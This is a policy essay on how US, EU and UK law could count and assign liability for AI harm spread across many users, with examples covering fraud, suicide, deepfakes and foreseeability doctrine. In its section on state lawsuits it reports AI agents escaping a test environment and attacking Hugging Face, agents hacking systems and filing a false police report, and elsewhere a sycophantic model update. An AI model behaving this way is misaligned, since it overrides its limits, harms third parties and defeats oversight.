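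The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* avoids all of this by setting no harm threshold. It treats a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, then applies the state's normal product liability law. One injury is enough for a claim, so nobody has to add up scattered harms. The developer is not liable if it proves that someone else substantially altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the change caused the harm. Product liability law mostly compensates people for physical injury and damaged property, so many fraud victims would probably still get nothing.

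This second bill would also require developers to keep logs, test results and incident reports for six years. If they failed to produce them, a court could assume that the missing records were unfavourable. The rule is worth borrowing for any aggregate test, since a regulator that had to count harms could use it too. Keeping logs conflicts with the case for deleting users' conversations quickly, so the law should limit which logs developers have to keep.

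Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have freed a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. The harm must result from a weapon of mass destruction, or from conduct with "no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a human did it.

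SB 3444 has no single-incident wording and no time limit, so a court could read it as covering a hundred scattered deaths. Its list of crimes is also much wider than California's, and includes crimes of negligence and helping or encouraging someone else's crime. That breadth would protect the public in an ordinary threshold, but here it would protect the developer. Grouping deaths together hurts the victims, as it does under an insurance ceiling. If a careless design contributed to 99 deaths, all the families could sue for negligence, but one more death might prevent any of them from suing.

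| | ARCH Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Strict liability | Normal product liability | Removes liability |
| People harmed | 100 deaths or 500 physical injuries | One is enough | 100 deaths or serious injuries |
| Property damage | Over $1 billion | No minimum | At least $1 billion |
| Period | One event or any 12 months for people; any 12 months for property | None needed | None stated |
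| Could scattered harm qualify? | Yes, expressly | Yes, one injury at a time | Probably, to victims' disadvantage |

SB 3444 seems unlikely to become law. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that it took a markedly weak approach to liability. OpenAI had testified for the bill, but in May it disavowed the liability protection and endorsed SB 315, which Illinois later enacted (Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026). The state senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

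### Harm that comes through a criminal

Asbestos and DES injured people directly, but in fraud, cyberattacks and violence, a criminal uses the model to harm the victim, and defendants blame the criminal. OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of a man who died in the shooting has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

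Fraud victims may do even worse. A federal judge dismissed a proposed class action over scam apps in Google's app store, at least for now, because Section 230 protects platforms from claims over what other people post (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). The case shows how hard it is to recover from a company whose service the criminals used, although it didn't involve an AI model, and AI companies have less reason to expect that protection for text their own models write.

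The opioid cases are the nearest precedent, since many of the pills that killed people had first been sold illegally. But pharmacies and distributors had legal duties to watch for suspicious orders and could see unusual quantities going to particular places, whereas an AI developer may see only a polite request for a persuasive letter.

A statute should say whether harm counts when a criminal uses a model to cause it. The ARCH Act covers harm "caused by" a model and does not mention criminals, so developers would argue that the criminal was the real cause. SB 3444 uses "caused or materially enabled", which is clearer. That wording would be harsh in the ARCH Act, because a developer could owe damages for thousands of crimes without having been careless. The same wording would be reasonable in a law that only required developers to count and report the harm.

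## When could a developer have foreseen harm spread across many users?

A developer blamed for thousands of scattered injuries will probably argue that it could not have foreseen them. If a chatbot has 400 million users, the developer can't tell in advance which of them will rob a pensioner or act on a wrong drug dose. Many people use the model through another company's product, such as a tutoring app, and only that company may know who they are. Once a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model), it can't see the conversations, correct a mistake or take the model back.

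Opponents of New York's RAISE Act emphasized this issue. The advocacy group Alliance for the Future objected in *The Wrong Fix* that developers would be held responsible for harms they did not cause and could not control, even after other people had modified the model. The Disruptive Competition Project, run by a technology trade association, argued that outside auditors would have as much trouble as developers detecting critical harm in advance.

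### Which victim, which harm or how many?

The objection is much stronger against some meanings of "foreseeable" than others. A law might require a developer to foresee any of these:

| What the developer must foresee | Example | Can it? |
|---|---|---|
| The individual injury | This user will defraud that pensioner in March | Almost never |
| The type of harm | Some users will write scam messages | Usually, once the type is known |
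| The rough frequency | One fraud a year for every 2,000 users | Only with measurement |

Suppose each user has a 1-in-2,000 chance of committing a fraud with the model in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one fraud among n users is then:

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ

The chance of at least one fraud is 0.05% with one user, 39% with 1,000 and 99.3% with 10,000. With 400 million users, the developer should expect about 200,000 frauds, and chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 1,300. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the rate. If it is 1 in 4,000 rather than 1 in 2,000, there will be only about 100,000 frauds.

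An aggregate test counts total harm, so it doesn't require a foreseeable victim. But it must define each type of harm, and lawyers can define a type as broadly or as narrowly as suits them. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that schedules operations at a hospital and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, causing the patient's death. The family would call this a scheduling error that harmed a patient, which anyone could foresee. The developer would instead describe the exact chain of events inside the model, which nobody could have foreseen.

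Abungu wants courts to use the broad category of harm. He argues that developers choose to build systems that perform well but are hard to interpret or predict, so they should not escape liability because of that unpredictability. This argument fits an agent that malfunctions, but it is weaker for fraud, where a model that writes a persuasive letter is working exactly as its developer intended. His article also covers only personal injury by autonomous agents. In addition, a category as broad as "harm to the public" would make any harm foreseeable. A legislature can avoid most of the dispute over how broad the category should be by listing the types of harm in advance.

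Under California's AB 316, now law, defendants can't argue in their defence that the AI acted autonomously (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 316*, 2025). They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Nearly certain, but not intentional

In US tort law, people intend a harm if they act in order to cause it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. By that definition, a developer with 400 million users might seem to intend harm, because it can be substantially certain that some people will get hurt.

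In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the law professor Kenneth Simons distinguished knowing that an act will hurt a particular person from knowing that an activity will hurt some number of people whom nobody can identify, which he called statistical knowledge. One of his examples is a construction company owner who confidently predicts that building a tower will injure several workers. If the owner goes ahead and the prediction comes true, the law does not treat the injuries as intentional. If the site was reasonably safe, the owner may not even have been careless.

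Much of the difficulty is that anyone who repeats a small risk often enough becomes nearly certain to hurt someone. If that certainty amounted to intent, every large railway and car maker would be an intentional wrongdoer however careful it was, while a reckless firm with few customers would not. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential but non-binding summary of US law, therefore suggests treating near-certainty as intent only when the harm would fall on a particular victim or on someone in a small group of potential victims in one area.

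Statistical knowledge still matters for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Suppose a safeguard would cost the developer $20 million a year and prevent 5% of the 200,000 frauds. At $6,000 each, those 10,000 frauds cost $60 million. Leaving the safeguard out looks careless, even though the developer could not name any of the victims. Per user, the safeguard would cost 5 cents and prevent 15 cents of losses, so this conclusion does not depend on the developer's size.

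Drafters should be careful with words like "intentionally". A developer that accurately predicted a hundred scattered deaths would probably not have intended them, so under Illinois SB 3444 the victims' families would have had to prove recklessness, which is harder than proving negligence.

### When someone else commits the crime

Two sections of the Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm apply to harm that another person inflicts. Under section 19, conduct can be careless if it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else, such as handing car keys to a drunk friend. Section 29 limits liability to harm from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Someone who gives a child a loaded gun is liable if the child shoots a neighbour, but not if the child drops it on the neighbour's foot.

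If a developer carelessly lets its model give criminals detailed help with poisoning, a poisoner's free choice would not automatically excuse the developer under these sections. The developer's liability would extend to poisonings, whoever the victims were, but not to unrelated accidents. The Restatement thus comes close to requiring that the type of harm be foreseeable.

Courts may be less generous to plaintiffs than the Restatement. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, argued that on this point the Restatement recommends a change in the law while claiming to describe it. On their reading, a fertiliser company that knows terrorists can turn its product into a bomb could be liable to every bombing victim if it failed to take steps against such misuse. But in 1999 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer by the owner of bombed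 buildings. Steenson (2023) found that states have responded very differently to the Restatement's approach to foreseeability, and that some have rejected it outright.

The Restatement also cautions that crime is much less likely than carelessness. An opinion in a 2013 Iowa Supreme Court case against a bar quoted this. The caution is sensible for one evening at one bar, but it has little force for a company with hundreds of millions of customers.

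Goldberg and Zipursky were writing only about when a victim can sue, and took no position on whether governments should regulate businesses that make crime easier. Requiring a developer by statute to count frauds does not imply that the developer wronged anyone, so the fertiliser case is a weak argument against such a statute. But the legislature would have to create the duty. The sections above don't cover purely financial loss, and the Restatement's volume on economic harm recognises no general duty to avoid causing it unintentionally.

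### New York's three answers

New York's legislators considered two rules for harm that another person inflicts, but the enacted law contains neither.

| Version of the RAISE Act | When harm by another person counts |
|---|---|
| Printed 3 June 2025 | The developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" |
| Printed 9 June 2025, passed 12 June | The activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence", and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it |
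| Law as amended in 2026 | No separate rule, but the model must "materially contribute" |

The early wording, in the New York State Senate text, uses the same test as Illinois HB 3506. The test does not mention foreseeability, so auditors could apply it without asking what anyone at the company expected. Its weakness is that a developer could be responsible for a new kind of crime that no reasonable person would have predicted.

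Mowshowitz (2025), in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, quoted the stricter clause that the legislature passed and took it to mean that any developer who met its conditions had made a real mistake. The clause's phrase "probable consequence" is ambiguous when harm is spread across many users. Fraud by any one user is improbable, at 1 in 2,000, but fraud by some users is virtually certain. Because the clause refers to "the intervening human actor" in the singular, a court could easily consider only whether each user's crime was probable, which would exclude nearly all scattered crime.

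The requirement that the developer could have prevented the harm is more useful because it addresses Alliance for the Future's complaint about harms that developers can't control. The group also claimed that a developer would have to prove it was not responsible, but the clause doesn't put the burden of proof on the developer.

Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, noted that the final version removed the "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" language. Courts must therefore decide how "materially contribute" applies when a criminal intervenes. The Minnesota Legislature's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* (2026), a bill modelled on New York's, also has no rule for intervening people. Its threshold is much lower, at 25 people (including those with mental injuries) or $1 million, and it has no single-incident test.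 But the harm must come from a weapon or from criminal conduct with "no meaningful human intervention", so most fraud by human users would fall outside the bill.

### What developers have already published

Developers' own publications weaken the claim that diffuse harm is unforeseeable. OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT show how its knowledge grew:

| Date | What OpenAI published | What became foreseeable |
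|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | A safety report on GPT-4o that discussed users becoming emotionally reliant on it | A type of harm |
| May 2025 | An account of a GPT-4o update it had withdrawn for being too eager to please, which mentioned risks to mental health | A type of harm and one cause |
| October 2025 | The share of weekly users showing signs of psychosis, suicidal planning or emotional attachment | The rate of warning signs |

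Since October 2025, OpenAI has been unable to credibly deny that it can foresee conversations with suicidal users, though it still can't tell which of those users will die. The figures support a duty to find out how often the chatbot responds badly, but they do not by themselves show that OpenAI should have expected a particular number of deaths.

Reports on criminal misuse usually contain less information about frequency. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations, and a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered Claude's help with writing messages for romance scams. After that, romance fraud was plainly a foreseeable use of Claude. But a handful of cases can't show how many of Claude's users commit fraud, so the rate remained unknown, at least to the public.

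What a developer could have foreseen can depend heavily on the date. Adam Raine died in April 2025, after OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance but before it described the risk from an overly agreeable update. A law would have to specify how much a developer must know before its duties begin.

### Duties that begin on notice

The law could impose a duty once the developer learns of the problem. Road law works this way. *Addressing Liability Issues of Proactive Safety Improvements* (National Academies, 2026) quotes a rule under which someone suing a public body over a dangerous road must show a reasonably foreseeable risk of "the kind of injury" that occurred. They must also show either that a careless employee created the danger or that the public body knew or should have known about it. A road department that knows about a pothole can therefore be liable without knowing which cyclist will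 hit it.

An AI law could impose duties in two stages. A developer that learns a type of harm is occurring would have to measure it, and if it learns that the rate is high, it would have to act. Notice could come from the developer's own monitoring, a pattern of complaints, outside research or a letter from the agency.

California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident runs from its discovery. Gluck notes that New York's 72-hour deadline can start running once the developer has learned enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. New York's wording is better for diffuse harm because people often come to suspect such harm gradually.

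Notice-based duties do nothing for the people who are hurt first, and they reward ignorance. Ramakrishnan warned in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, even though society depends heavily on them to discover those risks. If only actual knowledge counted, a developer that never measured its users' distress would be in a safer legal position than OpenAI, which did measure it.

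### A duty to investigate

The usual remedy is to count what a developer should have known as well as what it did know. "Should have known" is vague, but sampling can make it fairly exact. If a type of harm appears in 1 conversation out of 10,000, a random sample of 30,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. If it appears in 1 out of a million, the same chance requires a sample of 3 million. A law could require a sample of a certain size and treat as foreseeable any harm that a competent review of the sample would have revealed.

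This also partly answers the Disruptive Competition Project's argument. Detecting harm before release may be hard for everyone, but after release the developer can examine conversations and complaints. The developer could require companies that build products on the model to pass on complaints and summary figures.

Reviewers who check samples tend to find what they have been told to look for, and they can still miss slow harms and well-disguised frauds. A developer that has investigated properly and found nothing should be able to say that such harm was unforeseeable.

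### A safe harbour for following a method

Developers might investigate more willingly if the law gave them a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from liability if it takes specified steps. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls this approach the carrot, in which companies earn immunity through measures such as outside audits and disclosure.

The RISE Act, a federal bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from civil liability if they published detailed descriptions of their models, including known limitations, according to Particle News' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits*. Developers would have to update the descriptions within 30 days of releasing a new version or identifying a significant failure. The protection would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

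Disclosing a limitation does little for the people it injures. A developer might disclose that its chatbot encourages delusions in 1 conversation out of 1,000, leave the fault in place and keep its immunity unless someone proved recklessness. A narrower safe harbour seems much better for aggregate harm. If a developer follows a published measurement method and the method fails to detect a harm, the agency should not penalise the developer for missing it. The developer would still have to deal with any harm it found.

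Even this version could lead developers to stop looking for harm once they had completed the official procedure. The protection should therefore lapse if a developer learns of the harm in some other way, and the procedure should expire unless the agency renews it.

### Open weights

The developer of an open-weight model can foresee the types of harm about as well as anyone else, and can foresee that some people will remove the safeguards. After release, it can no longer measure or reduce the rate of harm, so it could not fulfil a duty to fix every copy. A complete exemption would be worse, because a company could escape its duties by publishing the weights.

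California's SB 1047 divided developers' duties according to which copies of a model they controlled. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), developers would have needed the ability to shut down only the copies they controlled. But before release, they would have had to take reasonable steps to prevent critical harm from modified copies too, up to a limit on the computing power used for fine-tuning. This division is sensible, although perhaps no safeguard can survive determined modification.

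Some liability bills move responsibility to whoever changes the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) would make a company that deploys an AI system liable as its developer if the company made a material and substantial change to it. The federal AI LEAD Act (text on congress.wiki) would keep the original developer responsible for a defective product that was unreasonably dangerous when "misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". These rules can conflict when someone removes a model's safeguards, because that is both a substantial change and a foreseeable one. A legislature should decide which rule prevails.

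A company that runs an open-weight model for the public can sample conversations just as the developer of a hosted model can, so the duty to measure should pass to that company. This would leave out copies run on private computers. The following clause combines these answers.

> *This illustrative clause is not in any bill.* (a) Harm is foreseeable if the developer knew, or an investigation under paragraph (b) would have shown, that harm of that type was occurring or likely to occur, even if the developer could not have identified any victim or offender. (b) Every quarter, a large frontier developer shall examine a random sample of conversations for each type of harm that the agency lists, and shall review complaints, including those from its business customers. (c) The developer shall notify the agency within 15 days of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that a listed harm is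 occurring, and shall estimate the frequency of the harm within a further 60 days. (d) Harm that another person inflicts counts if the model made it substantially easier or more likely. (e) The agency shall not penalise a developer for failing to detect a harm if the developer followed the agency's current method and did not otherwise know of the harm. Each method expires after two years. (f) Before releasing a model's weights, a developer shall assess each listed harm on the assumption that some users will remove the safeguards. After release, paragraphs (b) and (c) apply to any large company that offers the model to the public.

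OpenAI's 2024 discussion of emotional reliance might not have met paragraph (c), because it concerned something that could happen. The behaviour OpenAI described in May 2025 probably would have met paragraph (c) if the agency had listed encouragement of delusions or self-harm.

### Dropping the question of fault

The ARCH Act would impose strict liability above its threshold, which would avoid much of this argument. Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to look for cheap precautions that a court might never think to require. Some versions are narrower, such as Rhode Island Legislature's *H 5224* (2025), which has a defence for cases where a model merely performed worse than expected and a human acting the same way would not have been negligent or committed an intentional tort or crime.

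Foreseeability still matters to some extent under strict liability. Courts generally limit strict liability to the kinds of risk that justified it, so the parties could still argue about whether the harm came from one of those risks.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it takes more account of benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. A developer that had to pay for all the harm but could charge for only some of the benefit might withhold a useful model. This is a reasonable concern about large-scale compensation. Haykel describes a no-fault alternative that pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame, although somebody would still have to fund it and decide which injuries qualify.

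Fault matters much less if a developer's only duty is to count and report victims. The law can reasonably impose that duty even on a developer that was not careless and did not foresee any victims.

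## What do platform, product and consumer law already cover?

Critics of an aggregate test can also argue, with good reason, that other laws already deal with scattered harm. Fraud is a crime everywhere, many places punish people who publish sexual images of someone without consent, and consumer agencies can sue a company whose product hurts the public. But most of these laws forbid harm without making anyone responsible for working out how much of it one model contributes to in a year.

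### Small harms to many people

The closest thing in US law to an aggregate test dates from 1980. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer agency, can act against "unfair" practices by most businesses, though not by banks. It explained in a policy statement that year that an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". In 1994 Congress wrote the core of the statement into 15 U.S.C. 45(n), under which a practice is unfair only if:

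- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury;
- benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

If a chatbot tricked 10 million users into paying $3 each, the individual losses would be too small to justify hiring a lawyer, but the FTC could treat the $30 million total as one injury. The FTC Act sets no numerical threshold for harm and no period over which harms must be counted. The FTC can group harms that result from the same company "practice", even if the victims have nothing else in common.

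In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this to a company that had made it easier for other people to commit fraud. Neovi ran a website where anyone could create a check by entering a bank account number, with little proof that the account was theirs. Over six years it froze more than 13,000 accounts for fraud, after users had drawn about $400 million in checks on them. Neovi blamed the fraudsters, but the court held that the company had also caused substantial injury. The court counted the time and trouble of getting money back as harm, so victims were harmed even if their bank refunded them.

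By the same reasoning, a developer whose model assists 200,000 frauds a year could be acting unfairly if it knows about them and doesn't add cheap safeguards. It would have a better defence than Neovi had, because a general-purpose model has many more legitimate uses to weigh against the fraud.

The test has other limits. Under the 1980 statement, emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, which makes the test hard to apply to delusions and dependence, although risks to health do count. Recovering money is also harder than it was when the FTC sued Neovi. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the agency can't use that kind of lawsuit to obtain refunds or take profits, so it usually has to go through a slower process first. Companies also don't have to report figures to the agency regularly, and it has to suspect a problem before it can ask about one.

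The FTC also has to be willing to act. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing tool, of unfairly supplying the means to produce fake customer reviews. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands. In December 2025, under new leadership but with no change in the law on small harms, the agency withdrew the resulting order, saying that it burdened AI innovation and that the complaint had not shown a violation.

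The FTC has since become more active. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. This investigation may produce better figures than anyone outside the companies has now, but the FTC need not repeat it next year or publish what it learns.

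### What the states are suing over

State attorneys general have similar powers and have moved faster. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the company's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

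California relied partly on a pattern of incidents, alleging that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The higher number came out through the state's investigation, which included a subpoena served at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state still complains that OpenAI is withholding details. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles out one company over a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

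California's Unfair Competition Law adds up small wrongs by penalizing each defendant up to $2,500 per violation. The total therefore depends on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 incidents counted once against both OpenAI entities, the maximum would be 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each of a million users whom OpenAI had misled about safety, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each entity.

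California courts have accepted large counts of violations. In 2022, an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants. A grouping problem therefore arises here too, and judges settle it after the event.

The Hugging Face suit is about loss of control and only loosely about diffuse harm, which Florida's suit addresses more closely. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, asking a court to stop what it called a dangerous public nuisance. The ten counts include negligence and strict liability, and the state wants up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The harms it cites include Adam Raine's suicide and the Florida State University shooting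 (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). Florida can put very different injuries into one case without a formula for adding them, but it will have to prove that OpenAI broke the law, whereas a duty to count harms would apply without that proof.

### A suit to stop frontier development

Four nonprofits are testing how far California's Unfair Competition Law goes. On 12 November 2026 they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, asking a judge to halt work on the most advanced models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists events that would each fall far below any catastrophic threshold. It alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false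 report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. The nonprofits treat these events as early signs of much larger harm.

That is a kind of aggregate argument, but the plaintiffs don't add up any harms, and they justify the remedy they want mainly by pointing to future catastrophe. They call five practices unlawful, including AI that improves itself and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No defendant had responded by the next day.

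The suit also shows why private enforcement is a poor substitute for a statute. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, and they can't collect penalties or damages. In 2023 the state's supreme court allowed an organisation to meet this requirement with staff time it had diverted to counter the practice, which may help these nonprofits. Even so, a legislature is better placed than a judge to decide whether an entire industry may continue, and the judge in this suit would have to decide that under a statute that doesn't mention AI risk or set a threshold.

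### Europe counts users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to regulating diffuse harm directly. It covers online intermediaries in general, but the duties on "systemic risk" apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them. Each year they must assess and reduce four kinds of risk:

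- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to elections, public debate and public security
- harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental wellbeing, and gender-based violence

They must also pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. This access matters because outsiders found it hard to study Grok's images. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access.

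The DSA addresses the accumulation of small harms indirectly, by assuming that a service with 45 million users can do harm on a large scale. It doesn't count victims, so a service with 44 million users that harmed one in a thousand would hurt 44,000 people without having any of the systemic-risk duties. But nobody has to prove a baseline or wait for harms to reach a total before the duties begin, which is a serious advantage for harms that are hard to measure.

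OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold for these duties. But the DSA's duties start only after the Commission designates a service, and it was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT when *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) was written. Designating ChatGPT as a search engine might also miss much of what people worry about, such as a user's nightly conversations about a delusion, which are neither web searches nor posts that other users can see.

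Hacker and colleagues found a wider gap of this kind. The DSA covers a false answer from an AI system built into a very large platform or search engine, but not models as such. A scammer can write messages with a chatbot and send them by email without involving any large platform.

### Where the two EU laws meet

The AI Act is supposed to cover the models themselves, but its definition of systemic risk requires the risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues considered three readings of that word:

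| Reading | Would ordinary fraud or false answers count? |
|---|---|
| The type of risk must be unique to the most advanced models | No, since older models pose it too |
| The most advanced models must make the risk significantly greater | Only if they add enough to it |
| The most advanced models must have the capability behind the risk, though others may have it too | Probably |

They preferred a broader reading but concluded that the second fits the Act best. The second reading has the same effect as comparing a new model with those already available, which removes most low-skill crime from an expected-harm estimate. Even a large risk is not systemic if older models pose about the same risk. Hacker and colleagues pointed out that sexualised deepfakes often come from image models far from the frontier. They also noted that a model can stop posing "systemic" risk because a better one appears,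 even if its users and harms have not changed.

When a model is built into a very large platform, the AI Act presumes that the company has met the corresponding model duties by complying with the DSA, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it works only if the platform's assessment examines what the model adds. Hacker and colleagues worry that separate assessments will miss harms that arise from combining the two, such as when a model produces sexual images and a social network spreads them.

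They argue that some harms are collective and exceed the sum of injuries to individuals, an objection that applies to every total in an aggregate test. If false answers make people stop trusting evidence in general, counting the people each answer misled will miss most of the damage. This seems right, but it is hard to turn into a threshold, and their own criteria for systemic risk contain no numbers.

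### Britain's one-to-one gap

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to search services, services that publish pornography and services where users can encounter each other's content. They must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Like the EU, Ofcom uses the number of users as a proxy for the amount of harm. In its guidance, it treats services with more than 7 million monthly UK users as large and expects more of them.

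Ofcom said in 2024 that a chatbot is covered if users can share its output with others on the service, if it searches several websites or databases, or if it generates pornography. A chatbot that only talks to one person at a time may not be covered. This limited Ofcom's investigation of X, which began in January 2026. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. In February the government promised to bring all chatbots under the illegal-content duties.

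Even that would leave a large gap. The wider duties would cover a chatbot's reply that encouraged suicide, because encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, but a wrong answer about a drug dose usually isn't illegal content.

### Laws written for one kind of harm

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is probably the closest US law to a prevalence rule. It applies to operators of companion chatbots, systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. Anyone injured because an operator broke the law may sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

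A count of referrals is useful, but it doesn't measure harm or bad replies, and it can rise simply because the company gets better at noticing distress. If a chatbot encouraged every suicidal user and referred none of them, the company would report zero. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar protocol and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human, but doesn't require a yearly count.

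Both laws bind the company that offers the chatbot. If a small firm builds a companion chatbot on a frontier developer's model, the small firm has to report, but the developer doesn't have to combine that firm's figures with those from fifty other firms using the same model. A fault that appears in all of their products could look minor in each report.

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, a rule the FTC enforces. The law helps one victim with one image, which is what a victim wants first, but it doesn't require a count of total images. Its definition of an intimate image would exclude many of Grok's pictures of women in underwear or bikinis, and its removal duties don't cover images that a person makes in an app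 and sends to friends.

Under California's AB 621, enacted in 2025, a company that supplies a service to a deepfake pornography site can be liable if it keeps supplying the service for 30 days after receiving evidence of what the site does. A similar rule could apply to model developers whose business customers cause most of a problem.

Totals exist only for child sexual abuse material, which US online providers must report to a national clearinghouse when they find it. The clearinghouse received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, but according to Bloomberg the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found the material in data it was gathering to train models. A regulator would have been badly wrong to treat that total as a measure of what AI models had generated.

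### Product law counts one victim at a time

Private injury suits are a slow and selective way to discover a pattern of harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, will make these suits easier. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which should include the developer of a model inside someone else's chatbot.

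None of these rules requires anyone to count harms across incidents, and the directive doesn't cover money lost to fraud. In the United States, the product-safety rule closest to a cumulative threshold is the three-lawsuit reporting rule in section 37 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, but it is uncertain whether a chatbot is a "consumer product" under that Act.

### Which harms does anyone have to total?

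Putting the laws beside the kinds of harm in earlier examples makes the pattern easier to see:

| Harm | Existing law that could apply | Must anyone produce a total? |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty deaths from wrong drug doses | Product liability; consumer law | No, though the EU AI Act can require a report on each |
| Sixty suicides after months of conversation | Companion-chatbot laws; product liability; state suits | Only of crisis referrals, in California |
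| 200,000 frauds with one model's help | Criminal law; FTC unfairness | No |
| Sexualised images on a public platform | DSA; Online Safety Act; TAKE IT DOWN Act | Large platforms in the EU publish how much content they remove |
| The same images made privately | Mostly laws on images of children | Only of reports about children |

Almost every row has a law in the middle column, as critics say, but there is very little in the last column, where they would need entries to show that an aggregate test is redundant. The worst gap is in the fraud row, because losses could exceed $1 billion without any company having to look for them.

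### Too many regulators, and the First Amendment

Adding another law would still have drawbacks. Suppose a 15-year-old in California dies after months of conversation with a chatbot. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will receive yearly referral counts, its Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can sue. The FTC can investigate the same company. An aggregate harm law with its own definitions would make the developer classify the same conversations again. That would waste money, and the totals might not match, which would make the figures less useful to the public.

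A privacy regulator may press a company to delete conversations quickly, while another regulator needs those conversations to estimate how common a harm is. If the company can't satisfy both, it will probably follow whichever regulator can impose the bigger fine.

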